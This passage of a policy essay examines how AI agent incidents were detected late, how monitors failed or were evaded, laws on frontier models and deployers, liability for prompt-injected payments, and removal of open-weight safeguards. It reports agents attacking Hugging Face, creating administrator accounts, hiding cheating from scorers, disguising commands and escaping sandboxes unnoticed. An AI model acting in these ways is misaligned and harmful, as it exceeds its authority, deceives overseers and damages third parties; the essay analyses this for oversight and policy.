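### Noticing in time to stop

All three organisations had the power to stop a run, but they lacked either a reason to use it or the readiness to act on one.

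| Incident | Began | Operator realised | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, breach of Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April, for the earliest | July 24 | About 3 months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months |
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | 3 days |

AISI had the loosest network controls of the three but detected the problem fastest, because someone was watching the traffic. Anthropic took the longest, and it concedes that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that layer failed, nothing else was in place to reveal the failure.

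Response speed matters because agents can take many actions before staff intervene. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in July, or roughly five a minute. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something serious. If staff can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. At the July rate, agents could take about 300 more actions in that hour.

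Still, the new rule corrects what went wrong on June 27, when staff found the message board and decided to let the run continue. A run now stops unless somebody can show that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on ways to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

Anthropic has gone further in its own tests of hacking ability. A classifier checks for attempts to probe or leave the environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay, but a false alarm now ends a legitimate test. The same interruption could cause serious problems for a company whose agent is halfway through the month's payments.

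Stopping a model everywhere is slower than stopping one run. OpenAI ended the active ExploitGym tests soon after the July 19 alert. By July 23 it believed it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main one. But on July 29 it found another version of the model still running. The agents had also created 22 administrator accounts, which staff had to remove. On the day of the alert, agents running on a different internal model had regained high-level access using material earlier agents had left behind.

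A developer with full control of its own servers needed ten days to find every running copy. This gives some idea of what a shutdown order would involve, though the search would have been harder if the developer had shared the weights with anyone else.

### What a monitor can miss

After the incidents, both companies tested whether their monitors would have caught them. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught them, and the classifiers in its auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. These results are useful but somewhat overstate how well the monitors work, because the developers already knew what to look for. OpenAI acknowledges that it used hindsight from its investigation to improve its monitor.

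Anthropic has a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. Reading an agent's reasoning can reveal what the agent intends, but it can also lead the monitor to repeat the agent's mistakes.

A monitor also needs an accurate record. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, and some found a way to run one command while appearing to run another. Wijk and colleagues found faked results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them small and easy to notice. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read. It is sensible to keep those logs where the agent has no access, as with the invoice company's list of approved suppliers.

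More capable agents may also be better at avoiding a monitor that works properly. In December 2026, AISI published tests in which it told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, according to 凤凰网科技. The figure was below 15% for earlier models. An even newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%.

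The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% (0.36 × 0.45). An earlier model that never refused could have had almost the same overall rate, so the figures show that models have become better at evading this monitor when they try, but not necessarily that they escape more often. I would still take the 45% seriously, because refusal depends on training and instructions, and Mythos 5 has shown that a model can reason its way past both.

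The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Simple arithmetic suggests why. If an escape takes m steps and the monitor flags each suspicious step with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that it flags none of them is

(1 − q)^m

If the monitor has a 10% chance of catching each step (q = 10%), a one-step escape goes unnoticed 90% of the time and a 20-step escape only 12% of the time. A stronger sandbox therefore makes a mediocre monitor more likely to catch an escape, because the agent must take more steps to get out. But the formula holds only if the monitor's mistakes are independent, and the persuaded monitor at Anthropic suggests they may not be.

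*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the source of these figures, concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, as it is in tests before release. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

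Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that nobody can contain what they can't see. This seems too strong. An agent with no network connection can't get online, whether or not anybody understands what it is doing, so as monitoring gets weaker, there is more reason to rely on barriers that need no judgement. However, many agents can't work behind such barriers. A researcher can cut a test agent off from the internet, but a Muse or a Dot has to browse, send email and buy things from strangers. Containing those agents depends largely on monitoring, which is getting harder.

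## Do current laws regulate the model, the developer or the deployment?

Current laws leave the owner of a Muse or a Dot almost free to decide how closely to watch it. American laws on advanced AI bind the companies that train the largest models, and mostly require them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for risky uses. Singapore has written detailed but voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents.

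### Three states with one template

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. So does Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Anyone who trains such a model has a few duties, and a developer with annual revenue above $500 million has many more. In New York, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, release a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The attorney general can seek up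 to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Illinois is the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on its findings. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, which is easier to establish than whether the model is safe.

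None of the three laws sets a score that a model must reach. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and New York's law lets developers change them if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That law would therefore have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to stop unilaterally, if it explained why.

The laws also focus on disasters. New York's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The California text that Counsel Stack reproduces sets the same minimum. In New York, the model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or, with no meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft. An agent could commit theft without oversight, but it would have to pay a forged $20,000 invoice more than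 50,000 times to cause more than $1 billion in losses. Even then, the thief would have tricked the agent into paying, and the agent would not have committed the theft itself.

The attack on Hugging Face might not have counted as a critical safety incident either. It caused no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses. The most relevant category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack met these two conditions.

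These statutes use "deploy" to mean making a model available to others, which the developer does. They place no separate duties on the company that uses an agent. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* confirms that New York's law doesn't regulate deployers or ordinary users as a class.

### Europe's rules for models and for uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models regardless of how customers use them. Every provider must document its models, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Principles to Rules* that providers of models that pose a systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

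Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on how it is used. The provider of a high-risk system has to design it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer has to assign competent people to do so and keep the system's logs. If the invoice company starts using its agent to rank job applicants, that use is high-risk even though the weights, harness and computer haven't changed. If the agent's maker never intended it for hiring, the company may legally become the provider and take on the maker's duties.

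The European Commission proposed amendments to postpone these rules, with deadlines of December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. So the rules for models took effect well before the rules for deployment.

### Singapore's advice to deployers

Singapore's framework focuses instead on deployment. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it in January as guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The government published a revised version in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

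IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do, which depends mainly on its tools and permissions, from how much it decides for itself, which depends on its instructions and how often a person steps in. An invoice agent that can pay only approved suppliers has a narrow range of actions, even if it never asks for approval. One that can pay anybody but has to ask each time has a wide range of actions but little autonomy. A company can therefore reduce risk by limiting either the agent's range of actions or its autonomy.

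The framework recommends limiting an agent's tools and data, requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, testing the agent before use, and introducing it gradually. The May version adds advice to monitor how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. This could reveal whether reviewers habitually approve everything, as Anthropic found in its experiment with paid testers. But companies are not legally required to follow this advice.

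### A shutdown power still in committee

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop their systems and let the federal government order them to do so. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for it. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

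A company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users, or suspend a single account or pattern of use. The last option matters for agents, because suspending one hijacked account doesn't interrupt anybody else's work. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. OpenAI took ten days to find every running copy of a model it had decided to stop. A delay like that could bring a penalty of up to $200 million, unless the company could show that it had acted as soon as practicable.

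The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began in a test with an unreleased model. An attack on a real company is arguably no longer part of a test, but the bill doesn't settle this.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Whom it binds | What it requires for agents |
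|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Offering such a model; extra duties normally start at 10^25 operations | Model's provider | Risk evaluation and incident reports for the largest models |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | A listed use, such as hiring | Provider and deployer | Human oversight and logs, if the agent has such a use |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; most duties need $500 million in revenue | Developer | A published framework and incident reports, usually within 15 days |
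| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Developer | A framework, reports within 72 hours and summaries of internal risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Developer | Much the same as New York, plus yearly audits from 2028 |
| Singapore's framework | A decision to deploy agents | Nobody; it advises deployers | Limited permissions, approval points, testing and monitoring |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Over $100 million of training compute and at least $500 million in revenue from the system | Company that runs the system and sells access | Ability to suspend users or shut the system down |

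The state laws may not last in their present form. Broadband Breakfast reports that another bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors published a summary, but not the text, of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws.

### Few developers, many deployers

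*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), gives several reasons for starting with the most advanced AI. Only a few companies build it, so a government can supervise them without a large new staff. New abilities tend to appear first in these systems, when society is least prepared for them. Other companies tend to copy what the leaders do.

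A regulator can't inspect the permissions that each of Muse's millions of users has granted, but it can send a team to Meta. Ball also lists tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, including making a model resist prompt injections and giving it to the government for testing before release.

There is also an economic argument for aiming rules at the developer, because such rules can take account of losses that no single customer could justify preventing. In the earlier example, better training saved the invoice company $180,000 a year. No single customer would pay $50 million for that improvement, but a thousand customers with the same problem would together save $180 million a year.

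Weights that a developer has published can't be recalled, which makes a rule that applies before release more urgent.

These arguments justify regulating developers, but they don't show that a developer can do the deployer's job. Meta can train a model to flag new bank accounts, but Meta doesn't know which suppliers a particular company has approved.

### Thresholds that miss models in both directions

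A threshold based on training compute is easy to apply, because the developer knows roughly how much compute training took even before anyone tests the model. But compute is a poor measure of danger, and it becomes a worse one over time.

Ball estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI algorithms was improving by about 400% a year. Suppose, more cautiously, that each year a developer needs a quarter of the computing it needed the year before to reach the same ability. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable model would take 2.5 × 10^25 next year, which is below the American threshold, and about 6 × 10^24 the year after, which is also below the European one.

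Ball worries about the opposite error. As companies train with more compute, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer advanced, and eventually reaches small firms that can't afford to comply. New York's amended law addresses part of this problem. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law now defines large developers by revenue instead of compute, so a small firm that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has only the lighter duties. The change doesn't address dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold.

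The Kill Switch Act instead bases its threshold on the price of computing. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the rent halves, it buys twice as many. The threshold, measured in operations, therefore rises as computing gets cheaper. This spares small firms, but it also means that a model of any given ability falls below the threshold sooner. The bill would have the Secretary update its definitions every year, which would help only if the updates kept pace with falling prices.

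A second difficulty is deciding what counts as one model. Ball notes that developers already change their models' weights almost weekly, and that some researchers are working on models that would learn continually. He adds that many earlier thresholds did not cover reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the main run. New York now counts that later training towards the 10^26-operation threshold. It also requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version, but the developer's own framework defines that term. Many small updates might never require a report, even if together they changed the model a great deal.

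Compute thresholds also don't account for changes to the harness. If a law requires a new assessment only when the model changes, a harness change that made a difference as large as the hundredfold one in OpenAI's experiments would not trigger an assessment.

### The proposal to limit models by a score

One answer is to measure what a model can do rather than how much computing went into it. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This would be an agreement between companies, but a law could use the same design.

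Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. If the probability rises to one in eight, the perplexity falls to 8, so a lower score means better prediction. Unlike a compute threshold, perplexity would reflect improvements from better algorithms.

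Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on scored tasks.

A developer could game a perplexity measurement by making its model's predictions less confident, so that the model looks weaker. If a model gives the right next word a probability of 0.9, its perplexity is about 1.1. Lowering that probability to 0.6 raises the perplexity to about 1.7, although the model still ranks the same word first. Testers with access to the model could correct for this, but a developer might find other tricks that are harder to detect.

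The point about reinforcement learning is more serious. A company near the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and give the model more practice at carrying out tasks. The model might become a much better agent with little change in its score. Mythos 5.1 learned to guess credentials through this kind of practice, so the limit could encourage a type of training that has already taught a model to exceed its authority.

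Kaplan's objections are strong reasons not to use perplexity alone as a limit. They matter less if a regulator uses perplexity with other measures to decide which models to examine more closely, because more mistakes are acceptable when choosing models to inspect than when choosing models to ban. Even a perfect measure of ability, though, would not show whether an agent has access to a bank account.

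The plan also needs somebody to run it. Ball warns that AI companies may break antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, when they share safety information with each other. He concludes that a government or private body must act as intermediary. An agreement between companies on how capable to make their products would probably need at least as much legal care.

### Regulating the company

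Ball would focus regulation on the company instead of the model. The rules would cover a leading company's research practices, its security and all of its models, including those it uses only internally. A regulator wouldn't have to decide whether an update had created a new model, because the company would be answerable for both versions.

This fits the summer's incidents well. At OpenAI, staff let the run continue after an alert, and nobody was running the monitors. An inspector might have found both problems by examining how the company ran its tests, but would have missed them by examining only the weights.

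Schuett and colleagues reach a similar position with a different argument. They recommend that regulators begin with broad principles, closely oversee how developers apply them, and add specific rules as knowledge improves. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed technical requirements, and that developers' interests differ from the public's. If the first assumption is wrong, detailed rules look better, since they are easier to enforce.

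In practice, the three state laws mostly regulate the developer. They apply to a company because of the size of its model, but most of the duties concern the company's conduct, including its security, its internal use of models and whether it keeps its promises.

Revenue is an imperfect way to identify the companies that matter. A well-funded laboratory could train a powerful model and use it internally for a year without selling anything. In New York it would still have to report critical incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a framework or send the state summaries of internal risk. Company rules also don't cover a firm that builds harnesses for other companies' models, unless the law defines the companies it regulates more broadly. The Kill Switch Act, for example, covers a company that operates a system incorporating someone else's model, provided the company meets the revenue test.

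Ball's full proposal is voluntary. Private bodies licensed by the government would certify companies that met a higher standard of care, and those companies would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly offered developers similar protection from liability for "critical harms" they hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, on conditions that included publishing a safety protocol. The protection in Ball's proposal gives companies a reason to join, but it may leave a victim with nobody to sue who can afford to pay. It also wouldn't clearly apply to prompt injection, because the forger who hijacks an invoice agent is not the developer's customer.

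### Who answers for the forged invoice?

Suppose the invoice agent follows an instruction planted in an email and sends $20,000 to a forger. The forger is guilty of fraud and owes the money back, but has probably disappeared with it. The laws on frontier AI don't specify who else should pay. New York's law creates no right for a victim to sue, and it lets a developer argue that somebody else was responsible. It also leaves existing remedies intact, so whether anyone else has to pay depends on older law and on contracts.

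The loss usually falls first on the deployer. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most business transfers. If a bank and its customer agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss, even if it never authorised the payment. The deployer gave the agent a valid login, so the payment passed the bank's checks.

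The deployer may also have been careless. Judges in American negligence cases sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, B, with the loss it would prevent. If P is the chance of harm and L is its size, leaving out the precaution looks negligent when

B < P × L

In the earlier example, a cap of $2,000 per payment reduced the company's expected loss by $180,000 a year. A cap costs far less than that to set up, so a company without one would find it hard to put all the blame on the model.

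The user, a bookkeeper who told the agent to pay the day's bills, will seldom have to cover the loss, because employers normally bear the cost of employees' honest mistakes. A bookkeeper who had secretly turned off the approval step might be fired, however. With a personal agent, the user and the deployer are the same person. American rules protect consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, but generally not against transfers made by someone they gave the means of access to, unless they had told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The rules were written for access given to people, and it is unclear how they apply to a Muse that a stranger has tricked.

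The harness maker is a better target for a claim if its software didn't work as advertised. Its check against the list of approved suppliers may have failed, or the software may have let the agent edit the list. If the check worked but the customer never switched it on, the claim is much weaker. Software contracts also commonly limit damages, often to the fees the customer paid.

A claim against the developer is the hardest to win. The company suing would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult because nobody has built a model that always resists prompt injection. Test results could help either side. If the developer had disclosed a failure rate of 0.1%, it could argue that it had warned its customers. Its position would be weaker if it had advertised a secure agent while withholding poor results.

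Some newer laws change parts of this. California now bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another party was at fault. The EU's revised rules on defective products cover software sold from December 9, 2026. But they compensate only people, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't repay a company for money sent to a forger.

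Responsibility can be unclear even within one firm. Joshi and colleagues cite accounts from financial companies in which the product team owns the model, engineers own the infrastructure and compliance staff own the policy, so no team can reconstruct who authorised a disputed action. IMDA advises organisations to define responsibilities beforehand, both internally and with their suppliers. For example, the invoice company's contract with the harness maker could make the maker responsible for enforcing the supplier list and the company responsible for keeping it accurate.

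### Bank guidance that leaves agents out

Banks have more experience than most firms in managing software that makes consequential decisions. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which defines a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a forecast of how many borrowers will default. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

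The definition also excludes software that follows fixed rules without a statistical or economic theory behind it. The guidance therefore doesn't cover a bank's own payment agent or a simple spending cap on it, but it covers a statistical model that flags suspicious payments. The guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

The exclusion doesn't exempt banks from managing the risk. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says that banks' general duties still apply to AI agents, and that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI. But the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to solve many of the problems themselves. It adds that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps, and that American lawsuits related to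 generative AI grew nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025.

Much of the guidance would suit agents well, even though it excludes them. It says a model's risk depends on its purpose and on how much of the business relies on it, and warns that even a sound model is risky if a bank misuses it. It also recommends keeping an inventory of models and checking the important ones more closely. A bank could apply all of this to its own agents without waiting for the agencies. It would still have to decide how to treat the invoice company's agent, because the guidance covers the models a bank uses, not software that logs in as a customer.

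## What can either approach do about agents that nobody supervises?

The forger who emails the invoice company can use an agent too. Suppose the forger downloads an open-weight model, runs it on a home computer, and tells it to identify the suppliers of a few thousand small companies and write each company a convincing bill. The forger is now the deployer, so no spending cap applies unless the forger sets one, no registry lists the agent, and nobody else reads its logs. If the developer trained the model to refuse this kind of work, the forger can retrain it.

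Most people who run open-weight models have honest purposes. A company that runs one can put all the usual limits around it, but has to supply them itself. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging and monitoring among the responsibilities of an organisation running GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The developer of a closed model can do some of this for every customer, including those who don't want it.

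### Why retraining works and a release is final

Alignment training mostly suppresses abilities that a model already has, such as writing a persuasive email or spotting a flaw in a program. The abilities and the refusals are stored in the same weights, so someone who has the weights can weaken the refusals by training the model further on examples in which it complies. This takes far less computing than the original training, because the model already has the abilities and the new training only has to remove the refusals.

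Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining, but AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that retraining on a small set of examples can undo the current ones in minutes. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, in a joint report (2026), put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing. Only one person has to pay this, since everyone else can download the result. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of copies of open models with the safeguards deliberately removed.

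Honest users can weaken the safeguards too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which retraining on harmless data damaged a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the damage. A company that retrains a model on its own invoices might therefore make its agent easier to trick without knowing it.

A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If 100,000 people have a copy and 99.9% of them delete it on request, 100 copies remain, and anyone who kept one can share it with everybody else. The developer can slow the spread by closing its download page, or publish a safer replacement, but criminals have little reason to switch. Licence terms don't help much either. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence prohibited.

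### How far behind open models are

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reached a similar result for general ability. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released in June, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability since January at four months. Its researcher Barry found GLM-5.3 slightly further behind on hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

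The gap has since stayed about the same, but open models can now do considerably more. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) tested a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had released in November. The model attacked three simulated corporate networks about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June. It refused none of the tasks, so the testers had no safeguards to remove.

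These models are also popular. The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* reports that Chinese models lead the usage rankings on Hugging Face and on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* describes how these models are spreading into factories, logistics and robotics. But the rankings don't measure how many copies run unsupervised. OpenRouter sends its traffic to companies that host the models and could monitor them, and once someone downloads a copy to a private computer, no ranking records its use.

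### What the House committees recommend

The House report, published on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation, found that American companies across the economy widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

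The committees treat this as a security risk. Their chairmen compare it with the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove, and argue that a model is harder to trace because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Smalley reports 12 recommendations, which include:

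- an American programme to build open-weight models
- an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure
- systematic testing of Chinese models

The list of models would help a company that had unknowingly bought a product with a risky model inside, but it would do nothing about the forger, who knows exactly what is running. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, but the forger could retrain an American model just as easily. A model's origin matters if the worry is dependence on China or a hidden flaw, but it matters much less once anyone can change the weights.

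### The case for publishing weights

The invoice company has good reasons to want an open model. It could keep its payroll and bank records on its own computers, and no developer could replace the model underneath the agent, as OpenAI can with a Dot. AISI lists both among the benefits of open models, along with safety research that needs access to the weights. Open models can also be cheaper. One long run of AISI's hacking tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

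Defenders can use the same abilities as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both can be right, because many hospitals lack the skilled engineers that Hugging Face has.

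### Deciding whether to release

The developer chooses when to publish a model's weights, and nobody can remove the model's safeguards before then. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners evaluated the model during those weeks, and Z.ai then published the weights under a licence with almost no restrictions. Two weeks is long enough to fix some urgent flaws but too short for most companies to replace old software.

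Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in place of a choice between open and closed. Most models would stay freely available. Above a set level of danger, only verified researchers could download the weights, much as medical databases restrict who may see patients' records. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox without getting a copy. Independent assessors would work out the worst that a model could do after hostile retraining, which AISI also considers one of the two most important measures for open models. (The other is filtering the training data.)

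Tiers work only if every developer keeps to them. Suppose five companies can build a model with some dangerous ability, and each independently has a 90% chance of withholding it. The chance that all five do so is 0.9^5, or 59%. Governments could impose a common rule, but the leading open models are Chinese, so American laws have limited reach. The White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly doesn't cover open models. China's government has more direct influence over these models, and in October it proposed export controls on some AI tools for finding software flaws.

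The standard for release can also loosen over time. Before publishing its open model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI retrained a version to behave maliciously and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues call this kind of standard a moving target. If each release is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the last, ten releases can raise the danger by 63% (1.05^10) even though each one passed.

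Moonshot has set itself a similar limit. In AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company says it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier" of hacking ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro is consistent with this aim because stronger closed models exist. But the rule allows open models to reach any level of hacking ability, as long as closed models reach it first.

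### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Retraining can easily remove a model's refusals, but teaching a model something it never learned takes much more retraining, so AISI favours filtering dangerous material out of the training data. In its work with the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile retraining as defences added afterwards, with no significant loss of general performance.

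Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have a model that writes good software, but finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as fixing one. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and practice tasks, and the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, and it matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

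An agent with a web browser can also look up some of what its training left out. Filtering training data does little about the forger's invoices, because removing everything a model knows about writing bills would ruin it for office work.

### Companies that rent out computers

The largest open models don't fit on an ordinary computer. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill four of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with roughly three trillion weights, would fill about 38. Compression can reduce the memory needed, but many people who want to run such a model will have to rent the chips.

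A company that rents out chips could verify its customers' identities, respond to complaints and shut down an agent that attacks someone. It would also shut down an abandoned agent once nobody paid the bill. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal mainly targeted training, though, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips.

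The argument for these checks rests mostly on this arithmetic rather than on cases where they caught an agent. A host may know that a customer has rented 38 chips without knowing what the customer is using them for. If the host reads the customer's data to find out, it takes away the privacy that made an open model attractive. A criminal can also choose a host in another country or settle for a smaller model that runs at home. The forger can probably use a smaller model, since writing a convincing invoice doesn't take one of Kimi's size.

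### Websites and banks that refuse strangers

Even an agent on a private computer needs other people's systems to shop or move money, and those systems can block it. United Airlines plans to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats, according to a November headline on the news site The Record.

Since a dishonest agent can pass for a person, a blanket ban on agents mostly stops honest ones. Banks are in a stronger position because they can hold suspicious transfers. The forger's agent can write the invoice without anybody's permission, but the money has to arrive in an account. Holding transfers helps against theft and fraud, but not against an agent that breaks into a network to destroy files, since that agent doesn't need to be a bank's customer.

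### Defences where the harm would land

The remaining option is to protect the target, where Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse. The invoice company's list of approved suppliers blocks payment to the forger whether a person, a closed model or a retrained open model wrote the bill. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes similar protection against biological weapons. It would have DNA manufacturers screen orders more strictly.

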